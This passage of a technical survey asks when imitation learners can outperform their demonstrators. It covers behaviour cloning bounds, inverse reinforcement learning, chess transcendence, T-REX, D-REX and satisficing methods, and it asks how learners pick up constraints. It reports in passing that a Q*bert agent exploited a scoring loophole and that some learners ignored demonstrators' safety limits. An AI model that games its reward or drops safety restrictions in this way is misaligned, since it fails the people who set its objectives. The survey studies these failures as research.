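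In tests on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the horizon once they had put rewards on a common scale. It did grow when the task was to close open brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex policy. For robotics, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) warns that training on the log loss cannot guarantee a good copy when actions vary continuously, as joint torques do, and neither the demonstrator nor the world is random. The walking figure also had continuous actions, yet its shortfall did not grow with the horizon, so imitation may work better in practice than theory can guarantee.

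### A proof of the ceiling

These bounds limit how far a learner falls below its demonstrator, but they don't explain why it shouldn't aim higher. For that, consider how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a), \qquad J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

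The frequencies $d_\pi$ add up to 1, and together with the reward they determine the return. Write $d_E$ for the demonstrator's frequencies.

Now take any policy $\pi$ whose frequencies differ from $d_E$. Both sets add up to 1, so if $\pi$ does something more often than the demonstrator, it must do something else less often. Call that neglected state and action $(s^*, a^*)$. Suppose the true reward is 1 for taking $a^*$ in $s^*$ and 0 for everything else. Then

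$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_E) = \frac{d_\pi(s^*,a^*) - d_E(s^*,a^*)}{1-\gamma} < 0.$$

Every policy whose frequencies differ from the demonstrator's is therefore worse than the demonstrator under some reward. A policy that matches them earns the same as the demonstrator under any reward. If the learner knows nothing about the reward, matching is the only way to guarantee that it does no worse than the demonstrator, but it also prevents the learner from doing better.

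In the earlier driving example, the fast, smooth driver finishes in 22 minutes and the instructor in 30. If passengers had booked a sightseeing tour and each minute earned $+1$, the faster driver would score 8 points less. We cannot rule out this reward from the recordings alone. The possible loss also grows as a policy moves further from the demonstrated behavior. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that for any two policies, some reward makes their returns differ roughly in proportion to a standard measure of the distance between them.

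A small example from Chakraborty and Ma (2026), *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, shows why imitation can stop at the demonstrator's level. A question has two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, and only one earns a point. The demonstrator answers $a$ with probability 0.52. A learner that answers $a$ with probability $q$ scores $q$ if $a$ is right and $1-q$ if $b$ is right, while the demonstrator scores 0.52 and 0.48. To do at least as well as the demonstrator in both cases, the learner needs $q \ge 0.52$ and $1-q \ge 0.48$, so $q$ must be exactly 0.52.

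If the learner also knows that the demonstrator leans towards the right answer, it can always answer $a$ and score 1. According to Chakraborty and Ma, though, establishing a lean of only $2\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, which is about 10,000 here. They also show that a learner avoids the problem if it can submit both answers and only the better one counts. That suits a program that writes code and can run tests on several attempts, but not a car approaching a junction, which gets only one attempt.

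The proof holds only if the learner must consider every possible reward, including one that increases when a driver hits the kerb. Assuming that shorter journeys are better would be enough to rule out the sightseeing tour and let the learner prefer the 22-minute drive.

### Why inferring a reward doesn't remove the ceiling

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks like a way out, because it trains a policy on a reward instead of copying actions. But it has to get the reward from the same recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) states the condition for optimality in terms of frequencies: a demonstrator has no shortfall under a reward exactly when no achievable set of frequencies earns more than $d_E$. If IRL settles on a reward $\hat r$ with this property, then

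$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) \le J_{\hat r}(\pi_E) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

IRL infers a reward $\hat r$ under which no policy scores higher than the demonstrator's. Training on $\hat r$ therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer a policy that would beat the demonstrator under the true reward. In the driving example, IRL can make the slow instructor look optimal only by giving minutes a weight of zero or more. At zero, the two drives tie, and the learner could pick the faster one only by luck.

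Ho and Ermon's form of IRL comes close to turning the proof into an algorithm. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes it as a max-min problem built on matching frequencies. The method searches for a reward under which the demonstrator most outperforms the learner, and adjusts the learner to close that gap. If we ignore the terms that keep the reward simple and the policy varied, the search ends when the learner's frequencies equal $d_E$.

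IRL handles random slips better. The Pac-Man demonstrator moved at random on 3% of its steps, and no sensible weighting of dots, ghosts, wins and losses makes those moves look useful. A policy trained on the inferred weights would not copy them and could play slightly better than the program it learned from.

### Chess players with a rating cap

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that people are often confused about how an agent trained only to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this happening in chess. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on people's games from the website Lichess in 2023. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character in a game's written record. It was never given a board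 or the rules, and the records did not include the players' ratings.

The group trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 therefore exceeded its cap by more than 400 points, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score more than 90% of the points. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

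The two successes depended on how the models chose their moves. Such a model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it samples continuations according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely ones more strongly, and near 0 the model almost always plays the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues got their high ratings at a temperature of 0.001.

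At temperature 1, they proved, a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source if all $k$ players face the same positions equally often. Its move probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, and so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x), \qquad R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

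Here $x$ is a position, $y$ a move, $f_i$ the $i$th player's move probabilities and $R$ the expected reward. Near temperature 0 the model instead plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Suppose three players each try the same three puzzles, and each goes wrong on a different one:

| | Player A | Player B | Player C | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
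| Puzzle 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Puzzle 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At temperature 1, an imitator has a two-in-three chance of solving each puzzle, so it averages 2, the same as each player. Near temperature 0, it picks the majority answer and scores 3. But if player B had also made A's mistake on the first puzzle, the majority answer would have been wrong and the imitator would have scored 2, no better than A or C. And if all three players had failed a fourth puzzle, the imitator would have failed it too at any temperature.

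The chess games fit this account. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to judge the moves of the model with a cap of 1000 in 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and the vote removes many of the blunders.

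The group suspects that the effect vanished at 1500 because the games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices were indeed less spread out at each higher cap. But this pattern rests on only three caps, and there is another possible explanation. Both successful models stopped near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

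This success is consistent with the proof of the ceiling. A model that always plays the most popular move chooses moves at different frequencies than its demonstrators, so it does worse than they do under some reward, such as one for playing like a typical amateur. Lowering the temperature amounts to guessing that the reward favors the most common action, which was a good guess in chess.

### How scattered the mistakes must be

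Sriraman and colleagues give a condition under which this guess is safe. In their model the demonstrator has an intended action in each state but, with probability at most $\alpha$, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. The noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$. If the learner can question the demonstrator about the states it reaches, it can recover the intended policy without knowing the noise, provided that

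$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad 1-\alpha > \alpha\rho.$$

The demonstrator takes the intended action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and any particular wrong one with probability at most $\alpha\rho$, so the condition ensures that the intended action is the most common. If the noise is spread evenly over 20 actions ($\rho = 0.05$), the demonstrator can act on noise up to 95% of the time. If all of it falls on one wrong action ($\rho = 1$), the limit is 50%. They point out that without some such assumption, it may be impossible to tell the intended policy from the noise, however much data there is.

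Learning from fixed recordings is harder. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate and $H$ is the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 21 at 3% noise and about five billion at 20%. This growth occurs in tasks where one slip spoils everything after it, because very few recordings reach the later steps unspoiled.

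In one test of this, small models were trained to add 31 numbers step by step, modulo 7. The demonstrator had a noise rate of 20%, and after its first error every later step was also corrupted. Models trained by behavioural cloning learned nothing useful. A learner that always took its own most likely step, and asked the noisy demonstrator what it would do next, reached perfect accuracy. Errors do less damage in chess, because the game goes on after a blunder and the later moves are still worth copying. In Pac-Man, too, the player can usually turn round after a wrong step.

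### Specialists, and facts that nobody knew

Voting is one way an imitator can surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and describe two other ways, skill selection and skill generalisation. To study them, they built a large network of invented facts, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained language models on the paragraphs. Each expert believed some of the facts and false versions of others.

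Denoising needs many sources whose errors are independent. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly near temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Skill selection applies when the sources are good at different things. Suppose a lawyer answers every legal question correctly but only 20% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90% of the cryptography text, a model that copies each in proportion to how much they wrote scores $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$ on each subject. Its overall score is therefore higher than either expert's, even at temperature 1, because each expert wrote most of the text on the subject they know best. If each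 had written half of the text on both subjects, the model would score 60%, the same as the experts.

The data therefore need sources with different strengths who mostly stick to what they know. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts $a$ and $b$, a model can surpass both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability that an example of that question came from that expert. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. This works even where outsiders share a misconception, which would defeat a vote if everyone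 wrote equally often.

Skill generalisation covers questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but no expert knows both. A model could combine the two facts if its training data contain enough examples of facts being combined. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model then answered 34% of questions that required combining facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut.

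Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%, but the group notes that this turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows each step. Their work leaves out what they call skill discovery, and the chess experiment doesn't include a case of it either. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

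### What a shared constraint does to the data

Imitation can thus correct a shortfall caused by scattered mistakes. Suppose a hundred people play Pac-Man under the rule against eating ghosts, and each forgets it once or twice, in different places. In any given position nearly all of them obey the rule, so an imitator that plays the most common move would follow it better than any of them. It would also avoid their scattered mistakes in collecting dots. To the extent that demonstrators earn little reward because they make different mistakes, enough recordings and a low sampling temperature could fix the problem.

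A shared constraint leaves a different pattern, because it makes everyone omit the same things. Suppose all hundred players, to be safe, also avoid dots near a scared ghost until the effect wears off. They all lose time in the same places, so the vote preserves the delay. If every demonstrator gives an action zero probability in some state, any weighted average is also zero, and neither voting nor selection can bring the action back. People who are deliberately teaching a rule may cause the same problem, since they share a reason to exaggerate. Ho and colleagues saw people take detours when showing which tiles were safe, and those detours could well fall in similar places across teachers.

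Voting can make this kind of shortfall worse. Suppose an instructor drives fast and smoothly in one of every twenty recorded stretches. An imitator at temperature 1 would drive that way about 5% of the time, but near temperature 0 it would never do so, because voting would filter out those stretches as if they were errors. The creativity claim is about blends that demonstrators miss, and voting discards blends that only a few of them find.

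Of the three modes, only generalisation could produce an action that no demonstrator took in a given state, by combining what demonstrators did in other states. For example, an imitator might combine fast driving on an empty road with long gaps in heavy traffic. But if a hundred people all avoid an action, they may have missed an opportunity or obeyed a rule, and the action's frequency in the recordings can't distinguish the two because it is zero in both cases.

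## What extra information lets a learner do better than its demonstrators?

A learner can safely try to outperform its demonstrators only if it has information that rules out some of the possible rewards, such as that passengers want short journeys. Researchers have tried several kinds of information, and each can turn out to be false.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that the learner knows the direction in which each feature counts. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. But Syed and Schapire define each feature so that more of it is never worse, which means that no weight is negative. They scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat learning as a game. The learner picks a policy $\psi$, and an opponent picks the weights that make it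 look worst beside the demonstrator:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\; \min_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1} \left[\, w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E) \,\right].$$

The value $v^*$ is the largest advantage the learner can guarantee. It is never negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator's feature totals are (3, 3) and the only other available policy has totals of (5, 4), a gain of 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the weight on the second feature. Even then the learner beats the demonstrator by 1, so it can count on at least that advantage without knowing the weights.

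The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy gains least over the demonstrator, and repeats. Finally, it returns a mixture that picks one of the policies it found at random for each episode. With enough rounds and recordings, the mixture earns at least $J_r(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$ with high probability.

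The guarantee fails if the learner has a sign wrong. For example, if less of the second feature is actually better, the policy with totals of (5, 4) could do worse than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire recommend that a designer who is unsure about a feature include it twice, once with its sign reversed. The opponent can then penalize a change in either direction, so the guaranteed advantage drops to zero. If the designer does this for every feature, the learner only mimics the demonstrator.

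They tested the method in a simulator of a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced his 2.23 collisions per second. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. It drove exactly the same way without demonstrations, so its good driving came from the signs of the features, which mark each feature as good or bad.

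Another demonstrator always drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The learner cut this to 0.5 but did not slow down to avoid the rest, because the true reward might have depended on speed alone, and a slower car would then have earned less than the demonstrator. As a result, the learner drove more dangerously with this demonstrator than with none.

Constraints create a similar difficulty. The careful instructor never follows too closely, so no policy can improve on him on this measure. If an opponent puts all the weight on following distance, the guaranteed advantage is zero, even though the 22-minute drive saves eight minutes. The algorithm would still favour the faster drive because it never reduces a weight to exactly zero, but the guarantee is only that the learner does no worse. To guarantee more, the designer would have to remove close following from the reward and limit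 it with a separate constraint.

### Learning from rankings

People may find it easier to compare performances than to list good and bad features. If the instructor says that his 28-minute drive was better than his 34-minute one, the learner has some evidence that minutes are bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network $\hat r$ gives a reward to each state, which in a video game is a few frames of the screen. For two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the network's total rewards give a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one:

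$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

If the totals are 3 and 5, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the rankings in the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that achieves a high total $\hat r$.

With ranked demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning can avoid limiting the learner to the demonstrator's performance, because a ranking doesn't imply that the best demonstration is the best possible performance. A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration look optimal but scores them all equally.

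For each of eight Atari games, the group took 12 recordings from a partly trained program and ranked them by their true scores. The learner beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth, Hero, the learner scored zero, while the best recording scored 13,235. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the best of three training runs.

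With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best human in three games out of five. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man. In Ms Pac-Man it averaged 551 points, while the average human recording scored 818. Brown and colleagues note that both games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing objectives such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. The 2018 Pac-Man experiment also fits that description, so T-REX is weakest on the kind of task where restraint conflicts with success.

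Rankings can be wrong too. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX coped with errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games. But in the racing game Enduro, the workers ordered only 58.6% of pairs correctly, and the learner's score fell from 587 to 0.03. Scattered errors can partly cancel out, but a misjudgement shared by all the rankers would carry over into the learned reward.

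*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives the learner a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps only rewards that are consistent with every limit. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, this can eliminate the true reward.

### How bad must the demonstrators be?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which a learned reward is good enough. Let the learned reward be $\hat r = w\cdot\phi$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and let the true reward be $r = \hat r + e$, where $e$ is the error in each state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy and $J_r(\mathcal D)$ the average return of the demonstrations. The learner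 is certain to beat that average if

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\mathcal D) \;>\; \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2\,\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrators' shortfall. The first term on the right measures policy error as the largest gap between the learner and the best policy in any feature total. The second measures reward error by adding up the largest error in any state over the whole discounted future. It has a factor of 2 because errors might make the learner's policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse.

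The second term grows quickly with error in the learned reward. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the maximum possible return is 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 in any state, the term is 2. If it is off by up to 0.1, the term is 20, and the theorem can guarantee that the learner does better only if the demonstrators' return is more than 20 points below optimal.

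The guarantee is therefore easiest to get with poor demonstrators. If people show restraint well but do the task badly, they may fall far enough short of the best possible performance that a rough estimate of the reward is enough. The learned reward has to be almost exact when demonstrators are already close to the best possible. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the Atari game Q\*bert, T-REX's learned reward predicted true scores badly, yet the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best recording. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed.

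### Rankings made from noise

The same paper introduced D-REX, which needs no human rankings. It trains a policy by behavioural cloning, then makes the policy act at random on some share of its steps. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, and recorded 20 episodes at each. They ranked episodes with less noise above those with more and passed the rankings to T-REX.

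The extra information is an assumption that the demonstrators do better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse. The learned reward then favours whatever becomes more common as play improves from random towards the demonstrators' level, and the learner can do more of it than the demonstrators did.

D-REX, again judged by its best of three runs, beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. Seven of the nine tasks were Atari games and two were simulated robots. The average gain across the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole worth almost unlimited points.

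In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, an agent was rewarded only with one point for every step it survived. It used no demonstrations, yet it beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games. D-REX scored higher than this agent in every game except Pong, so it had learned more than survival. But in some of these games, a learner can beat weak demonstrators without learning much about what they were trying to do.

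The rankings also needed some manual input. Without it, some agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive. The group fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

Noise can reveal a constraint, because random moves break rules as well as making play less skilful. A Pac-Man player who avoids ghosts will eat more of them when some of his moves are random, so D-REX should learn that eating ghosts is bad. But it could also learn a rule from an incidental feature of the demonstrations. If the instructor always drives slowly and random pedal presses sometimes make the car go fast, D-REX could learn that speed is bad because fast driving appears in the low-ranked recordings.

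### Knowing the goal

Some demonstrators know what to do but have poor controls. For example, a joystick may let a person move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along several at once. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (2025), Li, Jain and colleagues try to learn from such demonstrators by using one additional fact, that the task is to reach a goal. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, rewards progress towards the goal and ignores which actions the demonstrator used.

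The method starts with a network $f(s)$ that estimates how close a state is to the goal. In a demonstration of length $T$, the network's target for the state at step $t$ is $\delta^{T-t}$. With $\delta = 0.95$, the goal itself has a value of 1, a state ten steps away about 0.60 and a state thirty steps away about 0.21. The reward for a move is the increase in this value:

$$\hat r(s_t, s_{t+1}) = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t).$$

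An earlier method used the same reward but trained the network to give values near zero to the states the learner visited. The network therefore gave almost no value to a shortcut through unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues fixed this in two steps.

The method first estimates the network's confidence by having it evaluate each state several times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If the estimates vary no more than they do for states in the demonstrations, the method treats them as reliable.

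It then fills in the gaps. Suppose the learner leaves a reliable state thirty steps from the goal, crosses unfamiliar ground for ten steps, and arrives at a reliable state ten steps from the goal. The states in between get targets that run smoothly from one end to the other. For a crossing of $L$ steps that starts $a$ demonstration steps from the goal and ends $b$ from it, the target after $j$ steps is

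$$\delta^{\,a - (a-b)\,j/L}.$$

The state halfway across counts as twenty steps from the goal, so each step of the shortcut makes as much progress as two of the demonstrator's steps. Early in training, the method replaces most of these targets with zero, then phases them in. Without this precaution on one robot task, the learner relied on bad early guesses and failed.

In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, close to the optimum of 24, while every method it was compared with averaged more than 32.

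The group also used a maze in which the learner steers a moving point by accelerating it. The demonstrators could use only a tenth of the available acceleration. The table shows how often each method reached the goal and how often it used actions outside the demonstrators' range. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's frequency-matching method, and GAIfO is a version of it that matches only changes of state.

| Method | Reached the goal | Actions outside the demonstrators' range |
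|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 69% |
| GAIfO | 51% | 100% |
| GAIL | 69% | 71% |
| LfCD-GRIP | 100% | 100% |

GAIfO used the extra freedom at every step and still failed about half the time, so that freedom alone was not enough. Most of the gain in speed came from the older progress reward. The demonstrators averaged 264 steps, the earlier method 113, and LfCD-GRIP about 103.

On a real robot arm, the learner picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy cloned from the joystick demonstrations took 100. The group had trained both policies in simulation and placed the cube in one of three fixed positions.

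Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a clear goal state, which rules out tasks such as patrolling a building. The method also cannot tell which of the demonstrators' restrictions to keep, so it relies on all of them being interface limits that the learner may ignore. If a demonstrator took a longer route to avoid a flower bed, the method would still reward a path straight through it, as long as the path ended nearer the goal. There is a hint of this problem in the maze results, where the successful learner exceeded the demonstrators' acceleration limits on every step, even though the group presents those limits as imitating ones that engineers impose for safety and reliability.

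### Assuming that novelty pays

Another approach rewards the learner for doing things that the demonstrators did not do. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, train a model on the demonstrations to predict what happens next, and pay the learner for reaching situations where the model is wrong. Their objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_{r} \left[ J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) - \lambda\, N(\pi) \right],$$

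where $N(\pi)$ is the expected total prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts. The first two terms pull the learner towards the demonstrator under the least favourable reward, and the last pulls it away. The practical version adds a bonus for states unlike the others in the learner's recent experience. The group calls the combination double exploration.

The tests used six Atari games and very little demonstration data. Each demonstration was a tenth of a recording that ended when the player first died. The learner beat the expert in all six games and averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. In StarGunner, the learner averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495, but the standard deviation across ten training runs was 38,557, so that win could easily be luck.

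Most of the improvement came from novelty. An earlier method that used only the prediction-error reward beat the expert in five games and averaged 4.87 times the expert's score. A method that used only imitation beat the expert in one game and averaged 0.37 times the expert's score. On simulated robots, double exploration had a smaller advantage over the earlier method, and on one walking task the two scored almost the same, 998 and 997.

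Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the task itself rewards novelty, and they attribute its success partly to tasks that fit this assumption rather than to inferring the demonstrator's intention. Many Atari games do reward novelty, since a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new screens, but seeking novelty doesn't help a robot that must stand still.

When the goal is to learn constraints, rewarding surprise is close to the opposite of what a designer wants. Demonstrators who keep a rule never show what happens when someone breaks it, so the prediction model will probably be wrong about those cases. If none of the Pac-Man demonstrations shows a ghost being eaten, eating one is surprising, and the learner receives a bonus for it. The imitation terms discourage this, but the designer has to choose $\lambda$ well enough for them to outweigh the bonus.

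### Good enough for the demonstrator

The methods so far try to recover what the demonstrator wants to maximise. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions often settle for what is good enough. On this view, each demonstration met the demonstrator's standard, or aspiration level, at the time. That standard may change between demonstrations as the person gains skill or gets tired. The learner doesn't need to know the standard, because behaviour that does at least as well as a demonstration on every cost that could matter must also be acceptable.

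The method measures how far a learner's run $\xi$ is from beating a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ on every cost feature $f_k$ by a margin:

$$\text{subdom}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \sum_k \max\{0,\; \alpha_k (f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\}.$$

A feature adds nothing to the score once the learner beats the demonstration on it by at least $1/\alpha_k$. In the driving example, suppose the features are minutes and incidents of close following, where lower is better for both, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for minutes and 1 for incidents. Measured against the instructor's totals of (30, 0), a copy of his drive scores $1 + 1 = 2$. The reckless driver, with (20, 4), scores $0 + 5 = 5$. The fast, smooth driver, with (22, 0), has the lowest and therefore best score, $0 + 1 = 1$.

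Under this measure, a learner can't make up for tailgating by driving faster, because saving more time doesn't improve its score once it has reached its margin on speed. The measure therefore suits constraints better than a weighted sum does, since in a weighted sum enough of one good can outweigh any amount of another.

Shah and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the learner will on average be acceptable to at least a fraction $1 - m/N$ of new demonstrators, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the number that the learner has not beaten by the full margin on every feature. If 12 demonstrations out of 100 remain unbeaten, the bound is 88%. But the learner can't have fewer than zero incidents, so if every demonstrator keeps the rule perfectly, it can't beat any of them by a margin on that feature. The bound then falls to zero, although the method still penalises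 incidents.

In tests on five simulated tasks, the group counted how often a learner's run was at least as good as a demonstration on every cost feature, and compared this with how often one demonstration met the same standard against another. The main version of their method did better than the demonstrations on all five tasks, while T-REX scored at or near zero on all of them. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX earned an average official score of 199 points against 116 for the demonstrations, but it did so by letting the cart slide around far more, which the demonstrators might have wanted to avoid.

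Results with human players were mixed. On a lunar-landing game, the method's main version averaged 193 points, compared with 173 for the players and −569 for T-REX. The other four versions did worse than the players.

This approach needs much the same information as the motorway learner: a list of all the relevant costs, each with the right sign. Syed and Schapire guarantee a result relative to the average of the demonstrations, whereas Shah and colleagues try to satisfy each demonstration separately. If the list leaves out the carsick passenger's comfort, a learner can beat the instructor on every listed cost and still be unacceptable to the passenger.

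### When the learner can see the reward

Noothigattu and colleagues assume the simplest case, in which the agent receives its reward from the environment. The reward error $e$ in the D-REX theorem is then zero, so the learner beats its demonstrators as long as their shortfall is larger than its own policy error. The remaining difficulty is the ordinary one of reinforcement learning.

The T-REX experiments on simulated robots show how much this extra information helps. The table gives the distance each robot travelled with the best set of demonstrations supplied for it.

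| Robot | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

For Hopper, the rankings were almost as good as the reward itself. For HalfCheetah, they gave about half of the possible improvement, and for Ant, they made the learner much worse than its demonstrator.

A learner that receives the true reward can still fail to beat its demonstrators. It may explore too little or stay too close to the demonstrations it started from. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier method that combined demonstrations with true Atari rewards and beat the best demonstration in only 14 of 41 games. That figure is not comparable with T-REX's seven out of eight, because T-REX learned from deliberately weak players.

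A learner usually also needs an environment to practise in. T-REX, D-REX, LfCD-GRIP and double exploration don't need a known score, but they all rely on trial and error once they have a reward to pursue. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that any method aiming to surpass an expert needs access to a live environment. That is slightly too strong, because one version of focused satisficing trained only on recordings and beat the average demonstration on four of five simulated tasks, and the chess models surpassed their sources without playing a game during training.

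An observed reward also helps only with the goals it measures. The Pac-Man score rewards eating ghosts, so the learner still had to get the rule against eating them from the demonstrations.

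## When does mixing two policies do better than either?

An agent that can observe the task's reward could train one policy on that reward and the constraint together. Noothigattu and colleagues instead let an orchestrator switch between two policies, partly because they claim the agent may find creative blends that its demonstrators would miss. They cite one work for this claim, *Ethics as Aesthetic* (Ventura and Gates, 2018).

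Computational creativity is the study of programs that make things such as jokes, recipes and music. These programs produce candidates and keep those that pass an aesthetic test. Brown and Ventura (2022), in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, summarise how Ventura and Gates (2018) apply this method to conduct. The candidates are an agent's possible actions, and the test is an ethical theory. Ventura and Gates considered several classical theories and concluded that choosing one is fraught. They also proposed a second program that would invent sets of ethical principles, which people could then judge for novelty, usefulness, fairness and clarity.

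Brown and Ventura acknowledge that the 2018 paper, which Ventura co-wrote, offers no practical implementation. There was therefore no program to compare with a person, so none of this is evidence that machines mix policies better than people do.

Their follow-up gives some reason to distrust novelty as a guide. They tried to measure the value of a legal code by how much computation lies behind it, and its novelty by how little existing codes help to describe it. Neither measure shows whether the code is good. Changing every jail term from days to weeks, or reversing every judgment about who owns what, barely changes a code's complexity. A procedure trained on laws that presuppose slavery could score well on both measures. Brown and Ventura also argue that when an agent picks from a short list of behaviours, its justification is a more significant creative product than the choice. The Pac-Man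 orchestrator picks between two behaviours and gives no justification.

In the 2018 system, "creative" can only mean finding a good schedule for when to use each policy. There are still many schedules to search, since twenty successive choices between two policies allow about a million. Whether any schedule does better than either policy alone depends on the task.

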